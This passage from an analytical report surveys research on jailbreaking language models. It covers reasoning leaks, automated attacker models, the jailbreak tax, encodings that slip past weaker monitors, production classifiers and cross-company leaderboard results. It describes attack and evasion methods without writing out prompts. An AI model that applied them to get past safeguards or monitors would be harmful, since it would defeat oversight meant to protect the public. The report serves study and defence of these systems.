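A simple probability argument suggests why. Suppose each token of visible reasoning has at least a probability p of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it. The chance of at least one leak in L tokens is then at least

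1 − (1 − p)^L.

If p is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The calculation is the same for repeated jailbreak attempts, with attempts in place of tokens.

Extending the same chain of thought can't reduce the number of leaks, because the longer version contains everything in the shorter one. The claim that the chance of a leak rises towards certainty is more doubtful, because it requires p to stay above some minimum. A model that has firmly settled on refusing may have almost no chance of revealing a recipe later in its reasoning.

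The practical danger also depends on the attack. Someone who injects instructions usually wants to change the model's final action, so the large fall for R1-Qwen-14B may matter little. But a secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. With harmful requests, the reasoning may contain dangerous instructions even when the model's answer is a refusal. The judge checked only whether the text complied, not whether the instructions would work.

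Hiding the reasoning removes most but not all of this problem. Wu and colleagues cite a contest in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini, at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also take a harmful action before it answers. In a simulation of this, Phi-4-reasoning's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools, so this is only weak evidence of how commercial agents would behave.

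### Do the results hold for newer models?

Extra reasoning still helped against prompt injection in 2026, but the benefit can be small. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.6 Terra's reasoning effort from low to high cut the attack success rate within ten tries from 48.4% to 43.6%.

Differences between models are far larger. In the July 2026 prompt-injection test, attackers succeeded more than twenty times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, every model in that test used extended thinking, so reasoning alone can't explain the gap.

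In one comparison, attacks succeeded slightly more often when the model reasoned first. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 controlling a web browser. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when the model was thinking and never when it wasn't. The gap is too small to show that thinking hurts, but these results show no sign that it helped.

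The weak result for harmful requests has held up better. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied when refusal is determined in four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple detector on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the detector picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

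That doesn't make the reasoning useless, because some requests are easy to judge quickly. But Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. In 15% to 34% of the chains, the text alternated between favouring refusal and favouring an answer, and most of these shifts had no measurable effect on what the model did.

They then compared the same models with thinking turned on and off. At least 70% of requests had the same outcome either way, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, three models became more willing to answer in general, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more. A developer who tested only harmful requests would conclude that thinking made GPT-OSS-20B safer and the others more dangerous.

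These are moderate-sized models, and the largest commercial ones may deliberate more effectively. Ri and colleagues also didn't test conversations with several turns, where an attacker can adapt. None of these 2026 measurements tests Wu and colleagues' inverse trend, because they all score the model's actions or answers, not what it reveals while thinking.

### What reasoning training does to refusals

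A model may benefit from thinking and still refuse less reliably than it did before its developer trained it to reason. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters with matching versions that hadn't had the extra training. The reasoning models had learned from written examples of reasoning, through reinforcement learning, or by distillation, which means copying a stronger model.

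When the prompt forbade toxic language, the toxicity score was 13.5% for the original models, 20.9% after reinforcement learning and 40.9% after training on written reasoning. The original models refused 0.5% of harmless ethics questions, compared with 15.8% after reinforcement learning and 82.7% after training on written reasoning. Yet the models trained by reinforcement learning became more willing to answer questions about events after their training data ended, which they should have declined.

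This is good evidence that reasoning training can disturb earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence about jailbreaks. Kini and colleagues report that the safety score on adversarial requests fell from 80% to 20%, but that figure covers only the distilled models. The models trained on written reasoning also got almost no factual questions right, so the training may have damaged them more generally.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies models retrained on harmless data, suggests a possible mechanism. One test used a distilled reasoning model that complied with 44% of harmful requests even before retraining. In all 15 retraining runs, each on a fresh copy of the model, the internal signal of harmfulness stayed as strong as before at the end of the user's request. At the start of the model's reasoning, the signal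 fell to 60–70% of its original strength after retraining on general instructions, and to 80–89% after retraining on school maths. The model apparently still registers that a request is harmful, but less of that signal reaches the reply. However, retraining on harmless data is only a stand-in for full reasoning training.

Developers can try to repair the damage by doing safety training last, as OpenAI does in deliberative alignment. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a simpler method, which is to train the model on safe reasoning it wrote itself. This cut the average of Qwen3-8B's harmful-answer and false-refusal rates from 19.57% to 4.50% and largely preserved its reasoning ability.

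Ri and colleagues retested the method with harder requests. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another repair, which trains the model on about a thousand examples of safety reasoning, undid some of GPT-OSS-20B's existing refusals and raised its compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%.

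## Do attackers gain more from capable models than defenders do?

The studies of size and reasoning varied the model under attack but not the attacker. In practice, attackers get better models too, which they can use to write jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on a more capable model gives them better answers. Defenders also benefit, since a more capable model may be harder to fool and developers can use AI to look for weaknesses.

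### Capable models make better attackers

In a typical automated attack, one model receives a harmful goal, writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and tries again. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran four published attacks that imitate how people probe chatbots. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 open-weight attackers and 29 targets, including closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

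Safety-trained models often refuse to attack other models, so the researchers first trained the refusals out of the attackers. This barely changed the attackers' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects from physics to law. Each attacker then had up to 25 tries at each of 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the best attack.

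The attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. Scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy predicted attacking skill better than scores in science and engineering, which fits the idea that jailbreaking a chatbot is a bit like persuading a person. This is weak evidence, though. All the correlations were high because capable models do better in nearly every subject, and a psychology exam doesn't measure the ability to manipulate people.

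Giving the attacker a better judge made no difference to success within 25 tries, but it helped identify the attempt most likely to work. This could matter on a monitored service, where each failed try risks a ban.

Attackers may not need to remove a model's refusals before using it to carry out jailbreaks. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four ordinary reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine target models in ten-turn conversations. They used 70 harmful requests and counted only replies that AI judges gave the maximum harm score. For 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacking model got such a reply from at least one target. When asked directly, no target gave such a reply to more than about 4% of requests.

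Results varied widely across both attackers and targets. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on 12.86%, largely because it kept revealing its plan or losing track of its role as the attacker. Among the targets, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a maximum-harm reply to 2.86% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%. Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of reasoning models erodes the safeguards of earlier ones. Their experiment shows that some reasoning models can do this, but it didn't compare successive generations of attackers.

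### The capability gap

For a given target, Panfilov and colleagues found that success follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It is high when the attacker is much more capable than the target, and falls quickly once the target pulls ahead. To measure the capability gap, they first convert each MMLU-Pro score p into

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The gap is then

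δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

Across the targets that fit the pattern, the median curve is

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79.

Take an attacker that scores 62%, like the best one in the study, and a target that scores 80%. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The right-hand side comes to about −2.34, which corresponds to a success rate of 9%. Other pairings give very different results:

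| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success within 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% | +0.90 | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | 85% | −0.35 | 20% |
| 62% | 80% | −0.90 | 9% |

The formula gives the attacker's and target's scores equal weight by construction, so the predicted success rate doesn't change if both improve by the same amount on the logit scale. That prediction therefore can't establish that progress favours neither side. The evidence for the attacker's effect is fairly direct, since the researchers held each target fixed and varied the attacker, but the evidence for the target's effect comes from comparing models that also differed in their safety training.

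The curve also matters in practice for models already in use, because a deployed model's score stays the same while attackers upgrade. In the table, such a model might go from facing an equal to facing a much stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model. That could mean retesting often, since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A gap that small may not protect even a new model very well.

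The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages, which vary with the attack method and the requests tested. Better attack methods work across larger capability gaps between attacker and target. Every attacker did better on a second set of requests, chosen to be unambiguously dangerous, than on HarmBench, but the pattern held.

### Why did human attackers show almost no such pattern?

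Panfilov and colleagues also compared each target's capability with the highest success rate any attacker achieved against it. After they excluded four early Llama models, capability accounted for 83% of the variation in that rate (R² = 0.83). In the contest with human attackers, it accounted for about a tenth. The two studies measured rather different things, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

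One difference is the attackers. In the automated study, the closed targets outscored every attacker, so attack success fell most steeply where the attackers were weaker than their targets. Each attack also started afresh on every request and stopped after 25 tries. The contestants could adapt a trick that worked in one scenario to the next, and they had weeks to keep trying. A capable model may well resist a weaker attacker that has no memory of its earlier successes, yet still be broken by a large group of people who keep trying.

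The automated study also covered a wider range of targets, from models with about a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, whereas the contest concentrated on leading models. A narrower range of ability tends to lower R², even if the underlying relationship is the same.

The biggest problem is that newer models usually have both higher exam scores and more safety training, so exam scores partly reflect safety training as well as capability. Panfilov and colleagues deliberately use exam scores as a proxy for safety training, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use for it.

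The four excluded models are the study's best evidence on whether capability or safety effort provides the protection, and they suggest that it is effort. The three Llama 2 models were known for refusing too many requests, including some innocent ones, and Llama 3-8B had apparently had adversarial training. All four resisted far more capable attackers. Later Llama models were more capable but returned to the ordinary trend. There is still a reasonable case for leaving the four out of a forecast, since they are not typical of recent models.

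Hagendorff and colleagues' results also support this. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the older of the nine targets, was the second most resistant. The capability-gap curve is therefore a decent guide to how a typical model will fare against general-purpose automated attackers, but it is poor evidence that capability alone makes a model safe.

### Training a model to attack

The curve also uses an exam score to measure attacking skill, which fails if a developer trains a model specifically to attack. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) cites models trained this way that had only a billion parameters and jailbroke much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may miss such attack models, though they cite evidence that many of them do poorly against newer targets.

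Defenders can also train specialist models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI built from GPT-5.5, mainly to find prompt injections. In each round of training, the attacker receives a goal, such as making an AI agent leak private data, and control over a small part of what the agent will read. It can test drafts on the agent before submitting a final version. The attacker gets a reward if that version works, and the agent gets one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Because both keep learning, old attacks soon stop working and the attacker has to find new ones. OpenAI used about as much computation for this as for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models.

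The researchers then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the 2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, with GPT-5.1 as the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without testing it, did about as well as the human contestants. It did better when it could test drafts, and GPT-Red did better still. On ten other data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress. The two models share a starting point, so general ability explains little of that difference.

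OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked the finished model in the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. On one class of direct attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attempts, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The improvement carried over, though less completely, to kinds of attack and settings that OpenAI had kept out of training, where resistance was between 50% and 89%.

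The defender has some advantages here. OpenAI can query its own model as often as it likes without being banned, and it can see how likely the model was to produce each word. An outsider could do the same with an open-weight model, but Wallace and colleagues found that attacks tailored to one model often failed on another. Few criminals could afford a training run of that size.

It is less clear how much this improves security against other attackers. In the July 2026 prompt-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a model can evidently get much better at resisting its developer's attacker without improving much elsewhere. GPT-Red has also had less training on jailbreaks for forbidden content, so its success with prompt injection doesn't show that OpenAI could make the same progress against a would-be bioterrorist.

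### Have people lost their hold?

Panfilov and colleagues predicted that human attackers would become less effective as models passed human-level ability. They represented a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. On their median curve, this attacker jailbreaks a target with the same score on 31% of requests, and a target that scores 95% on about 11%.

People seem to be falling behind machines at attacking AI systems. Besides the GPT-Red result, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The people who automated their attacks may have been more skilled, so the study doesn't show how much the automation helped.

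Old human-written attacks also become less effective against newer models. When OpenAI replayed the contest's human-written attacks against GPT-5.6, none of them worked. But those attacks were written for earlier models, and the people who wrote them had no chance to revise them. Replaying them tests whether a model resists old attacks, which is much easier than resisting a person who keeps trying new ones.

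Persistent attackers have continued to bypass safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested up to late 2025, by which time the best models had overtaken PhD-level experts on its biology and chemistry questions. Finding jailbreaks became much slower, but the institute credits that to added safeguards. In June 2026, a security researcher got past Claude Fable 5's filters within 48 hours and extracted cyberattack manuals and chemical processes, according to Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026). This is a single press report about one researcher and gives no success rate, so it can't show how reliable the bypass was.

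Developers patch jailbreaks, as Anthropic did after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. But such a patch covers one known technique, and a human attacker can move on to another.

The forecast looks right about the direction but premature about the result, partly because it is based on an imaginary human attacker who has a fixed exam score and starts again on every request. Real attackers learn over months and share what they find. They can also use AI models, in which case their ability rises as the technology improves.

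### A better prize

An attacker's second gain comes after the jailbreak has worked. The earlier experiments with harmless questions showed that a jailbreak can make a model's answers much worse, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. This loss could help defenders, since a wrong recipe is of little use to an attacker.

Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested whether the tax persists. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak the researchers also tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, much as a serious attacker would. They measured the loss as

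1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it).

On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as it was allowed. The raw scores show what this means for an attacker:

| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, jailbroken |
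|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |
| Average | 61.2% | 40.8% | 83.6% | 76.5% |

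An attacker who moves from a jailbroken Haiku 4.5 to a jailbroken Opus 4.6 gains almost 36 percentage points of accuracy. About 22 of those points come from Opus being more accurate without a jailbreak, and the other 13 or so from the jailbreak reducing its accuracy less. More capable models therefore help attackers even if jailbreaks are no easier to find.

Much of the earlier performance loss from jailbreaks came from the target model failing to understand the request. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question, and weaker models often couldn't decode it. In a sample of transcripts the researchers read, models that decoded the question also tended to answer it correctly. Jailbreaks without encoding reduced Haiku's performance considerably, but the loss fell to single digits for the larger models.

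Performance falls more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Averaged over all models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where thinking before answering helps a lot, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it makes little difference. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, CloningScenarios accounts for nearly two thirds of the average loss. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because it is based on only five sets of questions, which differ in length and subject.

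They also ran a preliminary test of an agent on open-ended biology tasks, using a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse. Nine jailbreaks cut its score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the question sets. Small errors that compound might explain some of the larger drop on agent tasks. On GPQA Diamond, jailbreaking Opus at maximum thinking cut its accuracy by about 5.5%. If a project needed ten such answers to all be right, the same loss at every step would cut the chance of finishing by about 43%.

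This is the study's most encouraging result for defenders, because a real weapons project resembles the agent's tasks more than it resembles an exam. But the 40% figure is shaky, since the losses from individual jailbreaks ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% and the researchers had adapted the jailbreaks only roughly to work with an agent. A determined attacker would probably do better. An attacker can also check answers and ask again, which stops some errors from compounding.

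### Can a safety argument still count on bad answers?

Developers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. For frontier models, Anthropic's researchers advise against relying on the reasonable argument that successful jailbreaks will produce answers too poor to help, unless someone has measured the loss in quality for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

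The average loss may overstate the defender's advantage, because it includes many jailbreaks that an attacker couldn't use. Most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The strongest one, which an automated search produced, evaded the classifiers for 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts but reduced accuracy on the protected models by less than 5%. The UK AI Security Institute similarly reports that, in its own tests, its universal jailbreaks extract information about as accurately as a comparable model with no safeguards would provide it.

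This evidence is limited because Anthropic's study covers only the company's own models and uses harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful requests. The questions are also multiple-choice, and choosing the right option is easier than writing a usable protocol.

It is also unclear whether attackers can use a capable model to write their jailbreaks and still keep the tax low. In the earlier experiments, the largest tax, over 90%, came from automated attacks in which one model rewords the request for another. Two of Panfilov and colleagues' methods are of this kind, but their judge didn't check whether the answers were correct. Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks don't need a model to write them. There is good evidence that capable models make better attackers and that some jailbreaks now carry very little tax, but neither study shows how useful the answers are when a capable model does the rewording.

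### When the monitor is weaker than the model

Capability growth can also create a gap between a model and the monitor that protects it. Developers usually want a small monitor because it has to check a huge number of exchanges cheaply and quickly. But the model keeps getting better at reading unusual languages and encodings. If the monitor doesn't keep up, attackers can send messages that the model can interpret but the monitor can't, a mismatch that the UK AI Security Institute warned about.

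In Anthropic's transcripts, Opus 4.5 could decode several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not, so a monitor with Haiku's reading ability would have missed the content of messages that Opus understood. Weaker models are also worse at judging harm in text they can read. When Panfilov and colleagues had attacker models score the targets' replies for harm, the less capable attackers agreed less with a separate, specially trained judge.

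For now, attackers who exploit the mismatch between a model and its monitor get worse answers. In Anthropic's tests, some complex encodings evaded the monitoring classifiers 52–92% of the time, but they also reduced the protected model's accuracy by roughly a third. Simpler encodings did little damage to the answers but were mostly caught. The loss of accuracy shrinks as models improve. If the monitor stays the same, a future model could read the complex encodings easily and answer almost as well as it answers plain text.

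A developer could have the monitor block anything it can't interpret. That would close the gap but cause more false refusals, including for people who write in rare languages or work with unusual file formats. A larger monitor could interpret more but would cost more to run. Or the monitor could read the main model's internal signals, which may already reflect what an encoded request means.

Long tasks give even a weak monitor more chances to read what an agent is doing. When Anthropic's researchers told their agent to encode everything, only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns were encoded, depending on the encoding. The rest were in plain text, which a fairly simple monitor could have read.

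## Have the defences around deployed models improved?

A commercial chatbot is usually better defended than the bare models in most of the experiments so far, because its developer also runs filters, monitors accounts and patches known jailbreaks. The simplest way to test these extra layers is to have skilled people attack the finished service and measure how long they take to break through.

### From 10 minutes to 7 hours

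The best-known result of this kind came out in December 2025, in what the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes as the first public overview of two years of official testing. In tests for biological misuse, the UK AI Security Institute took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system with a public jailbreak, and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The testers had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the second system. It worked about as well as the public one had on the first, so reaching the same result took roughly 40 times as much expert effort.

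That is progress, but 7 hours is still only one working day for one expert, though the institute expects a novice would take far longer. The institute had also broken every system it tested, and Davies says defenders are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries.

Two systems are also too few to show a trend. The institute doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether one company improved its product over the six months or the later system came from a different, more careful company.

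The gains are also very uneven. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around 5 hours. The UK AI Security Institute found that, even within a single category, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

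The institute again credits company effort and each company's choice of which products get the best defences. The strongest evidence for this is that the same model can resist jailbreaking for 5 hours on one subject and 10 minutes on another. A filter built for only one of those subjects would easily explain the gap, but general capability can't. The weak link between capability and resistance in the 2025 contest also supports the institute's explanation.

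Effort may not fully explain the difference, though. The institute notes that a category with few innocent uses is easier to defend without obstructing legitimate work. Someone who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily rarely has a good reason, while security professionals look for software flaws every day. Equal effort might therefore provide less protection against hacking than against biological weapons.

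In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute promised regular editions. A second doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so more recent evidence has to come from other testers.

### How a production classifier works

The institute credits the progress to better refusal training, faster fixes for known jailbreaks and real-time monitoring. As an example of monitoring, it cites Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name.

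The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of what the filter should allow and block. An AI model uses the list to write many example requests and answers of both allowed and blocked kinds. The researchers then vary the examples by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and train two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, while the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway through. If a new danger comes up, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

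Anthropic first asked 183 people to attack an early version, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But this version refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run.

The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to get past eight levels of forbidden questions. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The first group's failure after 3,000 hours was therefore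 weaker evidence than it had seemed, since different people attacking a different version soon succeeded.

A 23.7% overhead is a serious expense for a company that serves millions of people. The successor system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduces it mainly by not using the expensive classifier on everything. A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. If the screen costs a share a of the model's own computation, the stronger classifier costs b, and a fraction f of exchanges reaches the second stage, the total overhead is

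a + f × b.

Suppose, for illustration, that the screen adds 0.5% overhead to every exchange, and the stronger classifier adds 30% to the 1% of exchanges the screen passes on. The total overhead is then 0.8%, compared with 30% if the stronger classifier checked every exchange.

The screen can use so little extra compute because it is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads internal signals the main model already computes. A probe may also narrow the gap between a capable model and a weaker monitor. The stronger classifier reads the request and the answer together, because some answers look harmless without the request.

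This arrangement has a weak point. The strong classifier never sees an exchange that the screen lets through, so the system as a whole can't catch more than the screen does. If the screen misses a share m₁ of attacks and the second stage misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the total share missed is

m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

Developers can respond by setting the screen to flag anything even slightly suspicious. A false alarm there only uses some extra computation, since the second stage makes the final decision.

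Cunningham and colleagues report that the system uses a fortieth of the computation that their stronger classifier would need if it read everything, and adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. It refused 0.05% of real requests. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. However, automated attacks have evaded deployed classifiers.

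### Who pays for false alarms

An average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused. If biologists send 1% of a service's requests and receive all of its mistaken refusals, then an overall rate of one mistaken refusal in 2,000 requests means that one in 20 of the biologists' requests is wrongly refused.

Something like this happened with Claude Fable 5. When the model's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that some of those requests would be harmless. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests and some of the flags were correct. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the model's biology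 blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Outsiders can see such changes too. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, repeatedly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts written by experts. Most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November 2026. But SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the share of benign prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% within days.

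A model's jailbreak resistance score can therefore go out of date while its name stays the same. Looser filters don't necessarily let more attacks through, since the developer may have learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. Testers have to run the attacks again to find out whether more of them succeed.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

Hours of expert effort are hard to compare across companies. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard avoids this problem by running the same fixed set of attacks on every model.

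Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, such as role-play, encodings and false claims of authority, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester built another 500 by hand. They ran all 1,500 through the companies' ordinary developer interfaces, with the production safeguards in place. The full set of 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as universal if it reached the 75% threshold in at least one domain.

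| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

For the two weaker models, the expert's results are more alarming than those from random search. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's. A practised attacker would probably succeed on the first or second combination. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any one model, and mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses that random search had exposed.

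The dollar figures are rough. The $58 is the money spent on testing Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and 63 slight variations on one idea are less useful than 63 different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding and confirming a single universal jailbreak in a chosen domain, correcting for near-duplicates. The estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology.

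Grok's weakest domain depends on the method. Hacking is the cheapest of its four domains by simple division, at $24 according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but the most expensive under the second method. The companies rank in the same order under both methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

### Why biology held

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, including the two that broke easily elsewhere. The likely reason shows up in another measurement by Timm and colleagues. They sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked them before the model had generated anything. For the more technical half of the requests, the rates were:

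| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Hacking | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Chemistry | 38.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.8% | 0% | 19.9% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 had strong filters for biology and little or no filtering elsewhere, and they resisted jailbreaks only in biology. Grok's partial filter for chemistry evidently wasn't enough, since chemistry was its cheapest domain to jailbreak by the second cost estimate. This matches the British finding that companies have defended biology far better than other subjects.

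GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an early filter isn't the only way to prevent universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's service blocked few plain requests about chemistry or explosives at this stage, yet no combination was universal. Something later in the process must have stopped the attacks, such as the model's own refusals or a check on its answers.

The judge missed about a third of real jailbreaks in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They probably aren't spread evenly, because the judge also missed about 27% in explosives and still recorded universal jailbreaks there. Even so, the misses make the zeros in biology less certain.

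A model can still give harmful answers even if it has no universal jailbreak. In July 2026 researchers at the technology company Cisco got biological weapons information out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates as high as 88% and no fully resistant model. This is a press account of a company's own test, and the test counts answers to individual questions, which are much easier to get than a technique that works on three quarters of the questions.

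### What can a search that finds nothing prove?

Timm and colleagues never found a jailbreak to price, so the entry "above $14,200" is a minimum they inferred from the size of the search.

Suppose a fraction p of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for a given model. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss every one of them is

(1 − p)^1000.

The chance of finding no universal jailbreaks falls to 5% when their true rate, p, is about 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. If they were more common than that, the search would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one. After n attempts with no successes, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

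If at most 3 in 1,000 combinations work, an attacker choosing at random must try at least about 330 on average to find one that does. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing one combination gives the attacker's minimum average cost.

The minimum therefore depends on how long the search ran rather than on how good the defence is. Twice as many failures would have doubled it. It is the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 in biology and for Fable 5 in every domain, so it can't show which of two unbroken models is stronger. It also applies only to the average attacker, since a lucky one might succeed on the first draw.

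Random search is a poor way to predict whether a skilled attacker will succeed, as the results for Grok and Gemini show. The expert's 500 failed attempts against Fable 5 and Sol are therefore stronger evidence of jailbreak resistance than the 1,000 failed random attempts.

The test's biggest limitation is that every attack was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, so the omission matters most for Fable 5 and Sol. It probably makes the gap between the strongest and weakest models look larger than it would be for a determined attacker, although the weak models would still be far easier to break.

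The leaderboard also shows only how models performed when they were tested. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, a few weeks before the press reported that Anthropic had loosened the model's biology filter. The biology result therefore applies to a stricter filter than the one people were using by August.

### Did newer versions get worse?

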